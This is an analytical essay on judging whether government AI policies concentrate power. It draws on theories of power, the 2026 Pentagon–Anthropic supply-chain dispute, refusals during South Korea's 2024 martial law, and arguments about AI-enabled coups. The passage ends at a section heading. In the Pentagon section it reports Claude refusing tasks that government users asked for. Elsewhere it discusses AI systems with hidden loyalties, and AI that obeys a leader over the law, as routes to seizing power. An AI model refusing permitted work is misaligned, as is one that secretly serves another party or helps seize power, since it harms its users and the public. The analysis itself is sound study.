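# Assessing government AI policy for its effects on the concentration of power

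## What is a power analysis of an AI policy?

A power analysis of a policy on artificial intelligence (AI) is a study of who gains and who loses control over institutions, such as companies, public agencies and armed forces, because of that policy. It is unrelated to the statistical power analysis that researchers use to choose sample sizes. A policy can shift control even if the people who wrote it were thinking only about safety, security or growth. For example, if a benefits agency hands the first decision on every claim to an AI system run by a single supplier, an analyst would ask who can now make the agency act and who can stop it.

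Before the change, a minister who wanted more refusals needed thousands of caseworkers to cooperate, and any of them could object, work slowly or talk to a journalist. After it, adjusting the system's settings may be enough to increase refusals overnight. Whoever can make that adjustment has gained power, and that might be a senior official, an engineer at the supplier, or both. The people who wrote the policy may only have wanted to shorten the queue.

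A power-concentration assessment is a power analysis that an analyst writes at a set point in policymaking, with a stated method and under her own name. Its findings depend a good deal on how she defines power, and theorists disagree about the definition.

### What power means

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can get his way despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He distinguished it from authority, which means roughly that a particular group of people will obey a particular command. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power. For Weber, it gains authority only if it can issue orders that the others obey because they are orders, whatever the content, and supervises how they carry them out. He added that the transition is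 gradual, with many steps between owing money and debt slavery. The benefits agency's supplier starts out like the big bank, with power but no authority. It cannot command any official, but if no other firm can run the system, it can largely dictate the terms of the next contract, and an analyst who looks only for people who give orders will miss that.

For the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not have done anyway. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they were going to keep right. A policeman who diverts the same traffic down a side street does. Dahl turned this into a small formula. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power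 over B, in that one respect, is

M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President, and with probability 0.1 without one, then M is 0.3. If the appeal makes no difference, M is zero and the President has no power over the Senate in this matter, at least not by way of television. (Dahl also distinguished the base, means and scope of power from its amount, which gives later attempts at measurement somewhere to start.)

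The useful part of the formula is p₂. A minister's power over benefit refusals is the difference her instruction makes to the number of refusals, so measuring it requires knowing what the agency would have done without her. Dahl acknowledged that his formal definition requires observations that researchers often cannot make.

A power analysis also depends on whether unused power counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Weber and Dahl define power by its exercise, while others, such as Peter Morriss and Steven Lukes in his later work, treat it as a capacity that its holder may never use. The capacity view seems clearly better for assessing policy. A supplier that could switch off an agency's system has power over the agency even if it never does so, and officials who know this will negotiate accordingly. *Defining Extreme AI-driven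 Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, also treats power as a capacity. It borrows from Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others. The drawback of this view is that capacities are harder to observe than events, since the ability to order a shutdown may leave no trace unless someone uses it.

Stead and Hobbs's wording also covers both power over other people and the power to get things done, which many theorists distinguish. An agency that settles claims in a day instead of three months has more power to do its job, without necessarily taking anything from anyone. The same capacity becomes a problem when it lets the agency's head do without people whose cooperation she used to need. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post introducing an overview of the subject, connects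 the two kinds of power: automation could concentrate "the power to get stuff done" because it lowers the value of human labour and gives small groups large AI workforces. Some philosophers regard power over others as a form of the power to act, while others think the two concepts have little in common. An assessor can avoid this dispute by reporting the two kinds of change separately.

One objection from this literature, by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, is harder to set aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Young rejected the idea that power is something people hold in larger or smaller amounts, and with it the idea that domination means too few people holding too much power. She argued that in a country like the United States, power is widely dispersed but domination is still pervasive. If she is right, an assessor who finds no concentration of power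 has not shown that a policy leaves people free.

### Formal and actual control

Dahl tells a story about a corporation whose president announces new policies, and his senior staff immediately comply. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had first proposed every one of those policies to the president. The president has formal control, which is the authority that law, ownership or contract gives someone over an institution. But the head of sales seems to have a good part of the actual control, which is the ability to decide what the institution does, whatever the formal rules say.

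The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out how this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several. The superior may always overrule the subordinate. Neither knows at first how the projects would turn out, and each can spend effort on finding out. Say that the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior has the information, she picks the project she likes best. If she lacks it and the subordinate has it, she approves whatever he proposes, because a blind choice could be much worse and because their interests overlap to some degree. So the subordinate in effect decides with probability

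(1 − E) × e

If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, figures chosen only for illustration, the subordinate makes 81% of the decisions even though his superior keeps all her rights. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that tend to increase the subordinate's share, including overload, urgency and a requirement that several superiors agree before they can intervene. A benefits office where one official signs off thousands of automated decisions a day would meet at least the overload condition.

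In the model, an informed superior can overrule a subordinate at no loss to herself, so she can lose actual control only through ignorance. This limits how well the model applies to AI, because an agency can also lose actual control through dependence. It might understand perfectly well what is wrong with its supplier's system and still have nothing to replace it with.

A real example is the 2026 dispute between the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million and refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the department insisted on "all lawful use". When Anthropic would not agree, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined on March 3, under a 2018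 statute on supply-chain security, that Claude's presence in the department's systems was a significant risk. The department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic had trained into the model had already kept it from doing tasks government users requested, and held that the department could reasonably fear a defence system that might "fail to engage". In other words, the judges believed that a supplier had acquired some of the actual control over systems the department formally controlled.

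A month earlier, another court had reached a different view. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, ruling in California on a designation under a separate statute, found that the department's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The two cases raised different legal questions, so the rulings do not flatly contradict each other. Still, months of litigation did not produce an agreed account of what the supplier could do inside the department's systems, and an ordinary assessor will have far less information than a federal judge.

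### Extreme concentration and the shifts below it

Much of the recent writing on AI and power is about catastrophe. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario with three components. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. Second, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the result becomes entrenched, meaning that it sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

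Each component can come about in several ways. An actor might acquire power through sole access to the best models or the hardware that runs them, or through another advantage that AI multiplies, as when a government adds AI to an existing security apparatus. Disempowerment might come through a coup, mass surveillance, or an economy in which most people's labour no longer earns much. For Stead and Hobbs, entrenchment includes cases where a society can no longer do without AI systems, and cases where leaders no longer need the officials and officers who might once have removed them.

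This describes the worst case well, but it would be nearly useless as a test for individual policies because almost every policy would pass. No procurement rule disempowers a majority of humanity, and Stead and Hobbs say that not every level of AI-enabled concentration is an extreme risk. Their second component also requires someone to have already exercised the power. An assessor who waits for that will be too late, particularly if the third component follows quickly.

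Policy work therefore needs a wider definition: a concentration of power is a shift of power towards fewer people or organisations, who face fewer effective checks. The benefits agency example could easily meet this definition.

The argument for catching such modest shifts is that they may build on one another. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI-enabled concentration would probably be self-reinforcing, since those who hold power tend to entrench themselves and could use their advantage in AI to do it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a related point in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Many people focus on deliberate seizures of power such as AI-enabled military coups, but she thinks gradual processes, like rising economic inequality and the public's declining ability to understand the world, could be just as dangerous. These are informed judgements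 about the future, and they do not establish that small shifts usually grow into large ones. Most probably do not. But a small shift is easier to reverse than an entrenched one, which is a decent reason to look early even if most of what one finds is harmless.

### What to assess, and which questions to keep apart

"Policy" here covers laws, executive orders, procurement rules, voluntary accords between governments and companies, and public AI projects such as a state-funded computing centre. The definition is broad because power can shift through measures other than new AI legislation. In the Anthropic dispute, for example, the government used a proposed contract term, determinations under existing procurement statutes and, as Mondaq notes, a presidential order that all federal agencies stop using the company's products. Voluntary accords are included because a company can gain or lose actual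 control through a promise that no court would enforce, as long as the parties keep it.

For any of these policies, an assessor should ask separately whether power shifted, whether checks on power weakened, and whether the shift is bad. People tend to treat these as one question, and the same dispute shows what they miss by doing so.

On the first question, there is little doubt that the department gained power. It showed that it could exclude a supplier that refused its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, wrote that a contractor in this position must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If other suppliers draw the same conclusion, the department has gained power over them as well, without doing anything further.

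It is less clear whether checks weakened, partly because it is debatable whether a supplier's refusal was a check at all. To someone worried about domestic surveillance, it looks like one. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, saw it as an intrusion, and according to MeriTalk he welcomed the ruling because it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command. Anthropic sued twice and won once, which is evidence that the courts still worked as an important check.

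The third question, whether the shift is bad, is a matter of political judgement. Two readers could accept every factual claim above and still disagree, one believing that an elected government ought to have this power over its military suppliers and the other finding it alarming. An assessor can bring evidence to the first two questions. On the third she can set out the considerations, but her own answer deserves no special weight. If it influences her answers to the first two, people who disagree with her politics will have a fair excuse to ignore her facts. The definition of a concentration of power therefore includes fewer hands and weaker checks, but not whether the change is bad.

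### Which effects count as unforeseen

An unintended effect of a policy can still be foreseen. Policymakers often accept effects they expect but do not want because they judge that the policy's benefits outweigh them, as a doctor does when she prescribes a drug with a known side effect.

An unforeseen concentration of power is one that policymakers neither intended nor recorded as a risk when they adopted a policy. In the case of the benefits agency, the minister might have chosen a single supplier because she wanted to steer every decision from one point, in which case that effect was intended. Her officials might have written in their briefing that the agency would come to depend on one firm and recommended the contract anyway, in which case the dependence was known and accepted. Perhaps nobody realized, and so nobody wrote down, that caseworkers would lose their ability to object when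 they lost their jobs. Of these three effects, only the last is unforeseen.

What an assessment can achieve depends on whether officials intended an effect, knew of it and accepted it, or missed it. More analysis will not deter a minister who wants the power, though publishing it may help her opponents. If officials knew of the effect and accepted it, the disagreement is about how they weighed it. If nobody noticed the effect, a page of analysis at the right moment might have changed the policy, with little downside for anyone.

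An analyst can find such an effect without knowing what anyone intended. Dahl's measure M does not depend on what A intends, and it can even be negative. In his example, whenever a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, the son goes swimming instead. The father affects how his son spends his Saturdays, but not in the way he wants. Similarly, an analyst can ask how much difference the supplier now makes to the agency's decisions before asking whether anyone intended it.

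An analyst considers intent and foresight when classifying an effect, and under this definition she relies on written records, which are imperfect evidence of what people knew. Officials who foresee an awkward consequence have some reason to keep it out of the file, which would make a concealed effect look unforeseen. The opposite problem arises when a standard paragraph lists every conceivable risk, because then no effect would count as unforeseen. Outsiders can check written records, however, and it is hard to think of a substitute that they could also check.

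Henderson published her warning about other contractors in September 2026, more than six months after the determination it concerned. If the department neither sought that leverage in March nor noted it as a risk, any resulting concentration was unforeseen when the department acted. An official who uses the same statute next year and leaves the effect out of the file would also meet the definition, but could hardly claim not to have known about it.

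## Why would advanced AI weaken existing checks on power?

The benefits agency's caseworkers limited the minister's power, though nobody had hired them to do that. She needed them to act, and they could object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that much of what restrains leaders today works like this, and that advanced AI could remove it. In outline, the argument is:

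1. Rulers and executives have needed many other people to cooperate with them.
2. Those people could refuse an order, delay it or tell outsiders about it, which limited what a leader could do.
3. Advanced AI can replace many of them.
4. A leader who no longer needs people no longer has to worry about their refusal, so the check weakens unless something takes its place.

The claims about cooperation and refusal are based on observation, but the claims that AI will replace enough people to matter and that the check will then weaken are forecasts.

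Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. Large projects have also needed many people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Most of these people never refuse an order, but leaders often don't give orders they expect to be refused, so much of this check on their power is never observed.

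A few refusals may also achieve little. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the president. The next official in line then dismissed the prosecutor. Seeing the check at work requires a case where a leader gave the order and many people had the chance to refuse.

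### Who refused what in Seoul

At 22:27 on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand an end to martial law. Its members voted to end it shortly after 01:00, so anyone who wanted to prevent the vote had about two and a half hours. A Seoul court later sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). He has appealed, and the ruling is due on January 26, 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

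Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun commanded the special forces sent to the Assembly. Three days after the declaration, he claimed that he had defied the defence minister's order to drag lawmakers out because he judged it clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The Korea Times (2024) gave a slightly different account. Kwak told the Assembly that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors, and the paper reported that he halted the troops when field commanders said, "We cannot proceed." In that account, at least part of the refusal came from his subordinates. Prosecutors had detained Kwak on charges including treason, so he had reason to stress his disobedience, and Yoon's defence lawyers contradicted his testimony, according to The Korea Times (2025). But the Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from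 office in April 2025, accepted that Yoon had given the order.

Other refusals were more bureaucratic. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) lists several. The legal director of the military's counterintelligence command and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps reported that its orders were unlawful, and the corps sent no troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service did not carry out Yoon's telephone order to help arrest politicians.

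Some of the people on Won's list also cooperated. The national police chief did not arrest lawmakers, but he sent officers to the Assembly. According to Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling, Yoon telephoned the police chief six times and the police completely blocked access, so some lawmakers climbed over walls and others never got in. The court also removed the police chief, saying he had "actively disrupted" the legislature, as Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025) reported.

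The best-known refusal is now in dispute. Won credits Colonel Cho Sung-hyun with telling his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly is. Special prosecutors have since indicted him for his part in deploying troops, and say his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders", according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. They have evidence that he told units waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons, according to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*. No court has settled the dispute yet, so for now his case is weak evidence either way.

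It is also hard to say how much the delays achieved. The colonel who controlled the airspace over Seoul refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters through, because they would not clearly explain why they were coming. Won says this held them up for 40 minutes. The Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the helicopters began preparing for takeoff only at 22:55, nine minutes after the first refusal on Won's timeline, and then waited in the air for about 12 minutes. An account in Asia Business Daily blames much of the delay on the aviation unit, which had assumed its standby was a drill that the snow would cancel and had neglected its preparations. Twelve minutes therefore seems a safer estimate than 40 of how long the refusals delayed the helicopters.

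The Constitutional Court found that the quick vote was possible only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. This can't be tested, but it is plausible, since Yoon was calling for the removal of lawmakers precisely because they did not yet have a quorum. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, adds that the soldiers backed down when legislators told them of the vote, which was 190 to 0. Their backing down mattered because the vote alone did not end the crisis. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yonghyun Asked, "Can Troops Be Redeployed?"* reports prosecutors' finding that the defence minister was still asking Kwak, more than an hour after the vote, whether troops could go back in.

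People mostly resisted by asking for reasons, seeking legal advice, moving slowly and doing half of what their superiors wanted. Open mutiny was rare. Managers normally try to remove this kind of friction, and they are usually right to. Won accepts that it is undesirable for subordinates to question most of their orders. An organisation that automates its work for good reasons may therefore lose this friction without noticing that it served as a check.

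### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors for a coup in which AI does the work that people used to do.

One way advanced AI could weaken checks on power is by being loyal to an institution's leaders. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Under pressure to deploy quickly, its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody makes clear which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order. In another scenario, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put presidential directives first and include only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but this no longer stops the work.

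Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armies and governments, so they do not think the systems will be blindly loyal by default. But they worry that leaders have reasons to push for loyalty and some legitimate authority to demand it, that scrutiny tends to weaken in a crisis, and that nobody knows quite how to specify the right behaviour. For example, it is unclear what an AI system should do if a president and a parliament disagree about what is legal. The military lawyers in Seoul had to answer that question within hours. An AI system could answer it as well as they did, or better, but its developers and buyers will have decided beforehand how much legal doubt it takes to make the system stop.

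AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while actually serving someone else.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to strong capabilities. A few developers build the most capable systems, and rising costs or government centralisation could reduce their number. If AI begins to do most AI research, the leading developer might also pull far ahead of its rivals. A chief executive or government official could then reserve that developer's best systems for a few people, citing security or productivity. Those people would have help with strategy, persuasion and weapons research that nobody else could match, without a large staff who might leak their plans to a journalist. Exclusive access also makes the loyalty problems worse, because outsiders with weaker AI would find it harder to check what the leading systems had been built to do.

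Davidson and colleagues offer a rough calculation of how large an AI workforce could be. By 2030, they estimate, the largest AI company could have enough computing capacity for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of what a human brain performs range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the number of human-equivalent workers would lie between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰

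or between a million and ten billion. A range that wide is not much of an estimate, and the assumption about efficiency does most of the work. But the argument does not need ten billion workers, or even a million. It needs enough AI to replace the particular people whose refusal would count, and in Seoul they may have numbered no more than a few thousand.

Whether and when AI can replace those people is a separate question. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available, and that the two kinds of loyalty would matter only once armies, governments and similar institutions deployed such systems. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition used. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.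 In this part of the argument, they therefore describe a way the check could fail without estimating how likely that is.

### The slower economic route

A leader could also depend less on the public without anyone giving an illegal order. 80,000 Hours points out that governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because happier and healthier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, is spent on human labour. If automation diverted much of that money to the owners of AI systems, and AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, ministers would have more reason to please those companies and less reason to please everyone else. Strikes would also lose their force if nobody needed the strikers' labour.

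This argument seems right about incentives, but it leaves out voting. Pensioners in rich democracies generally pay less tax than workers, yet political parties still court them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would still have to win elections. 80,000 Hours replies that elections could happen too rarely to have much influence if change is very rapid, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them. The economic route is therefore most worrying where elections are already weak or likely to become so. This route is also entirely a forecast, since no government yet gets most of its revenue from AI companies.

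### What foreign policy experts expect

In 2026 CFR asked foreign policy experts to predict how AI would affect the distribution of power by 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, collected between April 30 and June 16, of which 237 covered every section. CFR recruited respondents by email from its members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI at four or five out of five, compared with 73% for international relations.

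The main question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, was "how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered on a slider from "highly concentrated", where two to three actors can build frontier systems (the most capable at the time), to "widely distributed", where dozens can. The answers split almost evenly, with 46% on the concentrated side and 54% on the distributed side. Of all respondents, only 10% were near the middle.

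Brandt and Segal say the 46% expect two to three actors, which is more specific than the data support. That group includes everyone on the concentrated side of the midpoint, and someone who expected eight developers had no obvious place to put the slider. The overall split also depends on the respondents' ages, since 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and only 32% of those aged 65 and over. Without the oldest group, about 57% expected concentration.

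The experts agreed more about companies and states. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and 68% expected productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors. Almost 70% named AI developers as the non-state actors likely to gain most. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep pace with AI.

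These figures are opinions from a group that CFR does not present as statistically representative. They are also only indirectly relevant to the argument from cooperation, because the main question was about how many actors will be able to build the best AI. A respondent could expect dozens of such actors and still believe that each of their leaders will need the cooperation of far fewer people than before.

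### What might keep power spread out

The same distinction limits the most common reply to the argument, that competition between AI developers will keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. Competition could well do that. 80,000 Hours accepts that slower developers may catch up if AI does not speed up AI research very much, and that strong commercial competition could put increasingly capable models in everyone's hands. This would weaken the argument about exclusive access, but it would not give a minister's subordinates back their ability to refuse orders. Three competing suppliers could each offer her an obedient system, and competition might encourage them to if she wants obedience.

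Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar issue. If they stay only a few months behind the best private models, opposition parties, journalists and smaller states will soon have nearly the same capabilities as a government. In Brandt and Segal's results, more than 65% of respondents thought that a major open release matching the frontier would spread capabilities more widely. A lag of a few months matters little in a slow contest such as an election campaign or a lawsuit, but it matters more if AI is improving very fast or a crisis is over in one night. A downloaded model also does not give anyone command of troops, and running it at scale still takes a great deal of computing capacity.

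The slow spread of technology through institutions is probably a stronger objection, at least for the near future. Armies and ministries adopt new technology cautiously, and as long as people hold the important posts, they can refuse to cooperate. But the average level of adoption could be a misleading guide to the risk. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. An army that is 95% human might still be vulnerable if the other 5% is autonomous, guards the capital and answers to one person. Davidson and colleagues also expect rivalry between states to speed up adoption in the institutions where caution matters most.

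The last objection is that AI agents may keep better records than officials do. Yoon gave orders by telephone, and nearly two years later the courts are still working out what a colonel told his troops at a bridge. A complete log of instructions to an automated system might have settled the question quickly, and a leader who knew about the log might hesitate to give an illegal order. Logging could therefore do part of the work of people who disclose wrongdoing, but it would not replace people who refuse orders, because recording an order does not stop it. Logs also help expose wrongdoing only if someone outside the leader's control can read them and act in time. 80,000 Hours expects powerful people in companies and governments to have reasons to hide what they are doing with AI, and they may well decide who can see the logs and how long to keep them.

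## How can an AI policy concentrate power without anyone intending it?

A policy can shift control by changing who can afford to build AI, who may use it and who supervises it. This can happen long before AI can replace soldiers and officials, which may be years away. Policies and proposals from 2025 and 2026 illustrate at least five ways control could shift, though the evidence that it did shift is much better for some than for others.

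### Compliance costs and licences

A safety rule often costs developers roughly the same amount whatever their size, because each needs the same audit, legal work and written plan. Suppose complying costs $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $50 million, but 0.05% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The bigger firm could end up with fewer rivals even if it opposed the rule.

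Illinois's SB 315, a state measure on the safety of frontier models, uses a revenue threshold to spare small firms. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, similarly reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hypothetical $5 million would therefore be less than 1% of a covered firm's revenue. But revenue indicates what a firm can pay, which may have little to do with what its models can do. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

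A threshold also doesn't limit expectations that spread informally. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments by large companies can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

Licensing could have a stronger effect, since a firm without a licence cannot operate. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which aims to find and fix software vulnerabilities, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates, including classified benchmarks and a review window before release. In August the leading companies agreed to a framework for these reviews, which the administration does not plan to publish. Adam Thierer of the think tank R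 Street called it a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Smaller developers fear that customers will treat a government review as a seal of approval. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, so firms that publish their models' weights may have no way to get one. But those firms also avoid the delay of a review, which could help them catch up. Nolan reports both views, but both are still predictions, with no figures on customers won or lost.

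The evidence about who shaped the rules is somewhat better. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials presented the framework. In the week of the June order, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that a developer was offering a full framework while the federal government was still looking for one. This was not improper, but few small firms could draft a national law, and a government that starts from OpenAI's draft will probably end up with definitions that OpenAI finds acceptable.

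### Reserving dangerous capabilities for approved users

The June order also encourages developers to give selected "trusted partners" access to their most capable models before everyone else. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, developers and the government choose these partners together, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the policy covers. Early access is meant to protect critical infrastructure. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a power company with early access can fix its systems before criminals get the model.

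A model that finds software flaws can usually do much else, so being on the list may give a partner a valuable head start on competitors that has nothing to do with security. The people who choose the partners also gain influence. For example, a bank that wants to stay on the list has a reason to avoid public arguments with the developer or the officials involved, even if neither ever threatens to remove it.

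This is an inference from incentives, and it would be hard to test because the administration has not disclosed who the partners are. Outsiders can't check whether the partners gained market share, or whether officials excluded a company for reasons unrelated to security.

### Slowing down together

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. To reduce dangers such as losing control of AI systems, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, while Trump blamed such concerns on "negative forces".

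Whether a slowdown concentrates power depends mostly on which developers it binds. If one developer is 12 months ahead of another and only the leader stops for six months, its lead shrinks to about six months and power becomes less concentrated. If both stop, the lead stays at 12 months, and the leader has six more months to sign up customers with little risk that its rival will release a better product. For much the same reason, competition authorities tend to distrust agreements between rivals to limit output.

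The effect also depends on what the companies slow down. If they delay releases but keep using new models internally, the gap between their capabilities and everyone else's will widen. Somebody also has to decide when to speed up again. If a committee of the leading firms decides, those firms will have gained control over the pace of the whole industry, including firms that aren't on the committee.

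Some advocates of an international halt to superintelligence concede that their plan could give authoritarians an opportunity, but think the present race is more dangerous. There is no observed shift in power to weigh against that judgement, because the September calls for a slowdown did not produce a binding limit on the pace of AI development. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House 17 days later covers audits and internal controls.

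### When a government and its supplier need each other

The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic grew out of a purchase. The department wanted capable software and Anthropic wanted a customer, but each later found that the other could seriously harm it.

The department held that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to write its "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, says he met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. In court the department produced evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break the company's terms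 of use. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department argued a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

Anthropic argued that the government punished it for keeping its two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The court said the company had already loosened its terms for national security work. In its October 13 petition for a rehearing by the full appeals court, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also complained that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had agreed that he broke the required procedure but called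 the error harmless.

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic forbids. The court described two limits, but Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC on November 20 that the company's terms also rule out weapons development and battlefield management software, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic could win in California and lose in Washington because the two cases involved differently worded statutes. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The 2018 law at issue in Washington covers the risk that "any person" will do so, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority still found enough risk because Anthropic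 trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse something and can send updates, so the ruling could apply to many other companies.

The case was still open in late November. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a department spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on November 18 the government asked the court not to rehear the case, saying it raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major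 cases since 2018.

Power appears to have shifted in both directions between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed, which suggests it could not easily do without them. But the Pentagon also asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, so a dispute with one supplier changed what other firms could buy. The California ruling limits this leverage. The Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but it may not use the wider measures at issue in that case to punish Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

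Anthropic survived the exclusion. It listed its shares on November 19 at a value that CNBC put at almost $2 trillion, about ten thousand times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A start-up with one large government customer could hardly have refused. Suppliers may conclude from the dispute that only very large companies can risk setting conditions. If so, a policy meant to stop private companies from limiting the military would leave the largest ones still able to do so.

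Some of this may have been intended. Judge Lin, in California, found that the department acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. If she is right, leverage over other suppliers was part of the purpose. The Washington majority disagreed and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The mutual dependence is a better example of an unintended effect, because neither side had an obvious reason to want it when they signed the contract.

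### Oversight from a single office

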